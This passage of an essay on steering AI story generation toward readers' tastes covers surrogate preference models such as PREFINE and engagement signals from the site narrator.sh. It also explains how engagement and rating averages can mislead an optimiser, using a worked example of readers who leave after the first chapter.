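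Another approach is to learn a model of the user's taste during the search. The user answers a few questions, and the model, called a surrogate, predicts the answers to the rest. *LAPPI* (2025) cites interface design research in which learning from a few preference questions reduced users' mental effort. *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026) takes a similar approach. In active learning, the program chooses the questions whose answers should improve the surrogate most. With stories, it might ask a reader to compare two that the surrogate can't separate. These comparisons help improve the surrogate, but they aren't a random sample, so the simple correction can't estimate a generation's quality from them.

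The surrogate can also replace the reader completely, as the vision-language model did in Miyazaki and colleagues' experiment with virtual creatures. In *PREFINE*, Ueda and Takayanagi (2025) built a simulated reader for each real one from as little as one past choice between two plots, or four film reviews. The simulated reader wrote three to five criteria and used them to guide up to seven revisions of a story. In 83% of comparisons, an evaluator model preferred the resulting stories to those from a similar loop with fixed criteria. On the film data, where another model rated the stories, the difference was much smaller, 7.49 out of 10 against 7.34. Fourteen graduate students who rated stories written for them also found that PREFINE's matched their tastes better.

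The real reader takes no part in the revisions, which is convenient but leaves no way to correct the simulation. A person who praised one slow, melancholy film might get a story that grows more melancholy in each of seven rounds. Asking that person to choose between the second and seventh versions would show whether the later revisions helped.

### What readers do instead of what they say

The hobby project narrator.sh writes serial fiction from users' ideas, one chapter at a time. According to Jetwu's *Evaluating LLMs on creative writing via reader usage, not benchmarks*, an optimiser uses readers' ratings of earlier chapters, alongside an LLM judge, to improve later ones. The site also records reading time, bookmarks, comments and return visits as further evidence of readers' preferences, and ranks models by how well they hold readers' attention.

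These signals come from people who chose to read a story, and they can cover whole novels, which few paid raters would finish. But they measure engagement, which is another proxy for quality. Reading time rises when a chapter is absorbing, long or confusing. A cliffhanger can bring readers back to a story that they later regret finishing. A search that maximised return visits might therefore favour stories that end every chapter on a cliffhanger and never resolve the plot.

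Average ratings also depend on which readers stay. Suppose 60 readers rate the first chapter 4 and 40 rate it 2, for an average of 3.2. If the 40 leave and the other 60 also rate the second chapter 4, the average rises to 4.0 even though the second chapter is no better. An optimiser would attribute the increase to whatever had changed between the chapters.

Another behavioural signal is which models authors choose when they write with AI tools. Jetwu considers it probably the most mature signal but far from ideal, because authors differ in skill and may choose a model for its price or speed. Narrator.sh had few users at the time, and recruiting testers on Reddit had produced some adult content, so the first readers' tastes may have shaped its results. The developer of a similar site commented that readers still leave mostly because of obvious faults such as repetition and forgotten plot points.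 If so, engagement may help remove these faults but be a poor signal for choosing between two competent stories.

The comparison would be fairer if the site showed each version of a chapter to randomly chosen readers and counted those who gave up. It could then ask a random sample of each version's readers, including those who had left, whether they were glad to have read the chapter. The correction used for a judge's scores could then show whether engagement had risen faster than readers' satisfaction.
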